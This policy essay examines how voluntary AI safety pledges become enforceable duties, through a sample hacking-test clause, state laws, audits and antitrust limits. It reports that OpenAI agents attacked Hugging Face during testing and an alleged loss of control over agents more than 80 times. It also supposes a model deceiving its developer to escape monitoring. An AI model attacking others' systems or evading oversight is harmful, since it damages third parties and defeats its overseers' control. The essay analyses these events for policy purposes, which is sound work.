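A safety standard should name the party responsible for meeting it. Many image generators built on another company's model left their images unmarked, and California's SB 1000 now divides the duty to mark images between a model's provider and its licensees. Wang and colleagues likewise recommend tailoring each pledge to particular companies, because some firms had promised to protect model weights even though they mostly didn't develop models.

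The best evidence for independent checks comes from the Gujarat experiment, where changing how auditors were chosen, paid and checked greatly reduced false reports of compliance. Publication matters because customers need to see a grade to act on it. AILuminate produced comparable safety grades, but developers could ask MLCommons to omit theirs.

The consequence can be the loss of a legal benefit rather than a fine. The Commission's power to withhold such a benefit probably mattered most in the European dispute over ISO/IEC 42001. Websites that ignored Do Not Track had no such benefit to lose.

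### Turning a pledge into a clause

In July 2023, seven companies promised the White House that they would have people inside and outside the company attack their models to find weaknesses. The promise covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". When eight more companies signed in September, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model. Neither wording required a company to test a smaller model, even one that was unusually good at hacking. The pledge also gave no criteria for how much testing was enough.

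A checkable clause for one danger, cyberattacks, could look like this. The numbers are invented.

| Question | Clause |
|---|---|
| **What is tested?** | Every new or substantially retrained model attempts 200 hacking tasks that its developer has not seen, with its safeguards on and off |
| **When?** | Before wide use inside the company, and again at least 14 days before release |
| **By whom?** | An auditor that the standards body picks at random and pays from a common fund, on a network that the auditor has confirmed is isolated. A named executive answers for the developer's compliance |
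| **What is published?** | By release day, the model version, the score from every attempt, the safeguards used and the reason for any redaction |
| **What follows a failure?** | The developer may not release or widely use a model that completes more than 20 tasks with safeguards on. If it does so anyway, it pays 1% of annual turnover and loses its certificate |

Suppose a model completes 31 tasks with its safeguards on. The developer improves the safeguards, the auditor runs 200 new tasks, and the model completes 12 of them. The developer can release the model but must publish both scores.

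Publishing every attempt prevents a simple form of cheating. If a model that is slightly too dangerous has a 10% chance of passing any one test by luck, a developer that retests it five times without changing anything has this chance of at least one pass:

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%.

The clause could also forbid a retest until the developer has changed the model or its safeguards.

The timing matters just as much. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office, the agents ran on experimental models in a test environment that OpenAI should have known was flawed. A pledge to test models before release would not have prevented an attack that happened during testing. The example therefore applies before wide internal use and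 requires an isolated network.

Under the clause, somebody still has to judge whether 20 tasks is the right limit and whether the tasks resemble real attacks, but outsiders can see those judgements and argue for different ones.

### Three state laws

California, New York and Illinois have turned parts of the voluntary system into legal duties. Their strictest rules apply to large frontier developers, companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

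| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Became law** | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025, amended 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| **In force** | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| **Deadline for reporting serious incidents** | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| **Independent audit** | Not required | Not required | Every year |
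| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

All three shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The New York dates come from *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the Illinois details from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

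SB 53 builds on what developers were already doing. According to its opening findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the major developers have made publishing safety frameworks an industry practice, but not all of them report consistently or sufficiently. The law requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including danger thresholds, the security of model weights and risks from internal use. It must also describe how the developer incorporates "industry-consensus best practices", which gives the Frontier Model Forum's guidance a legal role.

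A developer that breaks its own framework can now face a civil penalty, but it still chooses the framework's thresholds and can change them if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. A company that promises more takes on more legal risk, so the law could encourage weaker promises. Anthropic's separate compliance framework, which Nathan Calvin criticised as weaker than its voluntary policy, is the kind of document a company would write under this incentive.

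Negotiations also made the laws milder. Amendments to SB 53 reduced its maximum penalty from $10 million, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. New York cut its maximums from $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. New York's original act also required companies to avoid releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). The final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has no such rule. Earlier drafts had also required third-party audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

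The remaining fines are small for the companies concerned. A developer with annual revenue of $10 billion takes in $1 million in less than an hour. If delaying a model by a week would cost more than the fine, the fine alone gives the developer little reason to wait, even if it is certain to be caught. The EU's labelling rules would allow a $300 million fine for the same company. But a prosecutor could allege several violations at once, and bad publicity might cost more than the penalty.

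The laws also define reportable incidents narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring counts only if the deception shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. An AI agent could therefore break into another company's computers without the developer having to report it.

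OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August 2026, after its models attacked Hugging Face, it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The attack may have changed the company's mind, but a developer that expects to adopt costly safeguards also has a commercial reason to want its competitors bound by the same rules.

The law faced an early test the next month, when the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had released new models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Before SB 53, a watchdog could do little more than publicise a broken commitment, but the state attorney general, and only the attorney general, can now seek a penalty for one.

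### Lawsuits, buyers and insurers

Older, more general laws can also create consequences for breaking a voluntary promise. California's attorney general began a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August 2026 and subpoenaed OpenAI in September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The lawsuit followed in November (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

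The first page of the complaint cites state laws on unfair competition and nuisance, not SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested models under strict control and constant oversight, but did not follow its own internal policies. If a court agrees, other developers will have a reason to check that their published safety claims are true. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details. No court has ruled on these allegations yet.

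Public Citizen and three other groups have sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same unfair-competition law, in Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). They want a court order rather than damages. Only the state attorney general can seek penalties under each of the three AI laws, so the case could give campaigners a way to act when the attorney general doesn't. But lawsuits take years, and a company can reduce its risk of being sued either by keeping its promises or by making fewer of them.

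Large buyers could act sooner by making a clause like the one above a condition of purchase. They would have to refuse products that don't meet it. The car industry's slow adoption of ISO 14001 suggests that a request alone may achieve little.

Insurers could charge a developer more if its models did badly in tests. To set a sensible price, they would need to know how often incidents happen and what they cost. The state laws will help only a little, because they keep individual incident reports confidential and require annual summaries without company names. California's first summary is due in January 2027.

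### Who audits frontier developers?

Outside reviews of frontier developers, such as METR's reviews of Anthropic, are voluntary, and there is no agreed standard for what an auditor must examine. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a more regular system, in which independent auditors would verify developers' safety and security claims and assess their systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors would need secure access to information that companies don't publish.

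Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. A developer and its auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version engrossed before final passage, would also have given auditors access to unredacted documents and required them to explain any material failure to comply.

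Each developer still chooses and pays its own auditor, so banning pay that depends on the result removes only the most direct incentive to give a favourable report. Illinois could also have auditors assigned at random and paid centrally, as researchers tried in Gujarat.

The Illinois audits will also be narrower than METR's review. An auditor will check whether a developer followed the law and its own framework, so a developer with a weak framework could still pass. METR assessed whether the evidence supported Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was low.

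The engrossed bill required auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Financial auditors developed such standards over decades, but auditors of frontier AI have about a year before the Illinois duty begins. The standards authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan could fill this gap by certifying auditors, but companies that need to pass the audits would then have helped decide who may conduct them.

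### What competition law allows

Companies that want to set a strict safety standard together must also consider competition law. The Sherman Act in the United States prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union is similar. Five AI developers that agree on a common test of their models' hacking ability can each still decide what to build and when to sell it. But if they agree to delay their next models by six months, a court might treat the agreement as an illegal limit on supply, even if their motive was safety.

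A safety motive is not a sufficient defence to an antitrust claim. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned competitive bidding. The society argued that price competition would lead engineers to do cheap and dangerous work. The court held that companies can't justify restraining competition by arguing that competition itself is harmful. If AI developers agreed to slow down on the grounds that racing made them careless, they would risk making much the same argument.

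Companies can also misuse a safety standard to exclude a rival. In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a standards meeting with new members to vote down the use of plastic conduit. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the standard-setting process did not give one of those companies, Allied Tube, immunity from antitrust liability.

Legitimate work has some protections. Since 2004, US law has limited the damages a standards organisation can face if it notifies the authorities of its activities, but companies that take part and stand to benefit generally don't share this protection. Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan.

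Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a standard is normally lawful if participation is open, the procedure is transparent, anyone can use the standard on fair terms and nobody has to comply with it. The last condition is awkward for safety standards because a forum that requires its members to follow one loses this assurance. Its agreement can still be lawful if, for example, the benefits to consumers outweigh the harm to competition.

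The Frontier Model Forum designed its information-sharing system to comply with antitrust law. A law that requires testing avoids much of the antitrust risk, because each developer is obeying the state instead of making an agreement with its competitors.

### Objections to binding rules

Early rules can lock in a bad test. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, warns that acting too soon risks "entrenching ineffective policies", while waiting leaves society exposed. The report supports SB 53's approach, which lets companies design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose evidence that the government can check. This avoids writing a poor test into law, but it also leaves the law without a minimum standard of safety.

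Even SB 53 sets a technical threshold, 10²⁶ training operations, that could become outdated as more efficient training lets developers build very capable models with fewer operations. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from January 2027, but they take effect only if the legislature adopts them. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants a federal law that would let agencies start formal standard-setting and hold companies to the results. New York's law already lets its oversight office add some reporting and publication requirements. Legislatures can also correct mistakes in a statute quickly, as California did when it rewrote its AI labelling law within two months of the law's start date.

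The concern about small firms mostly doesn't apply to these three laws. Developers with revenue of $500 million or less don't have to publish a safety framework, and the penalties for breaking the main safety duties apply only to large developers. Smaller developers of frontier models must still report serious incidents and publish basic information about each model, such as its release date and intended uses. Large developers pay for the Illinois audits, which some industry groups still oppose, according to Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill*.

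The risk of rewarding paperwork is more serious. SB 53 mostly requires documents, and if auditors in Illinois only compare a company's records with its framework, the audits could achieve as little as certification did for Responsible Care. Requiring auditors to repeat a sample of the developer's safety tests would make the audits harder to pass on paperwork alone.

Reporting rules can produce useless paperwork too. The Frontier Model Forum warns that vague definitions lead to inconsistent reports, that broad definitions can bury important incidents among trivial ones, and that short deadlines encourage unreliable analysis. The states have largely avoided the deadline problem because developers can amend the first report later and it needs only a few basic facts, such as the date, a short description, why the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model. Their definitions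 may instead be too narrow and leave out serious warning signs that hurt no one.

Voluntary forums do tend to work faster. C2PA published its first full specification about a year after its founding, while CEN and CENELEC's AI committee took five years to adopt its first major standard for the AI Act. But a law can influence companies before it takes effect, as their early preparations for the 2026 labelling rules showed.

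Forums can also recruit companies that no single legislature controls. Developers from the United States, Europe, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates joined the Seoul pledge. But a law can affect products outside its jurisdiction when a company finds it easier to offer everyone the same product, which is why Anthropic's watermark for the EU also appears in text for American users.

Separate state laws could still leave developers with conflicting duties. So far the conflict is limited, because all three states use the "same core regulatory template", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Each state also lets developers follow equivalent federal incident-reporting rules instead. Illinois will accept a federal substitute only if it includes independent audits.
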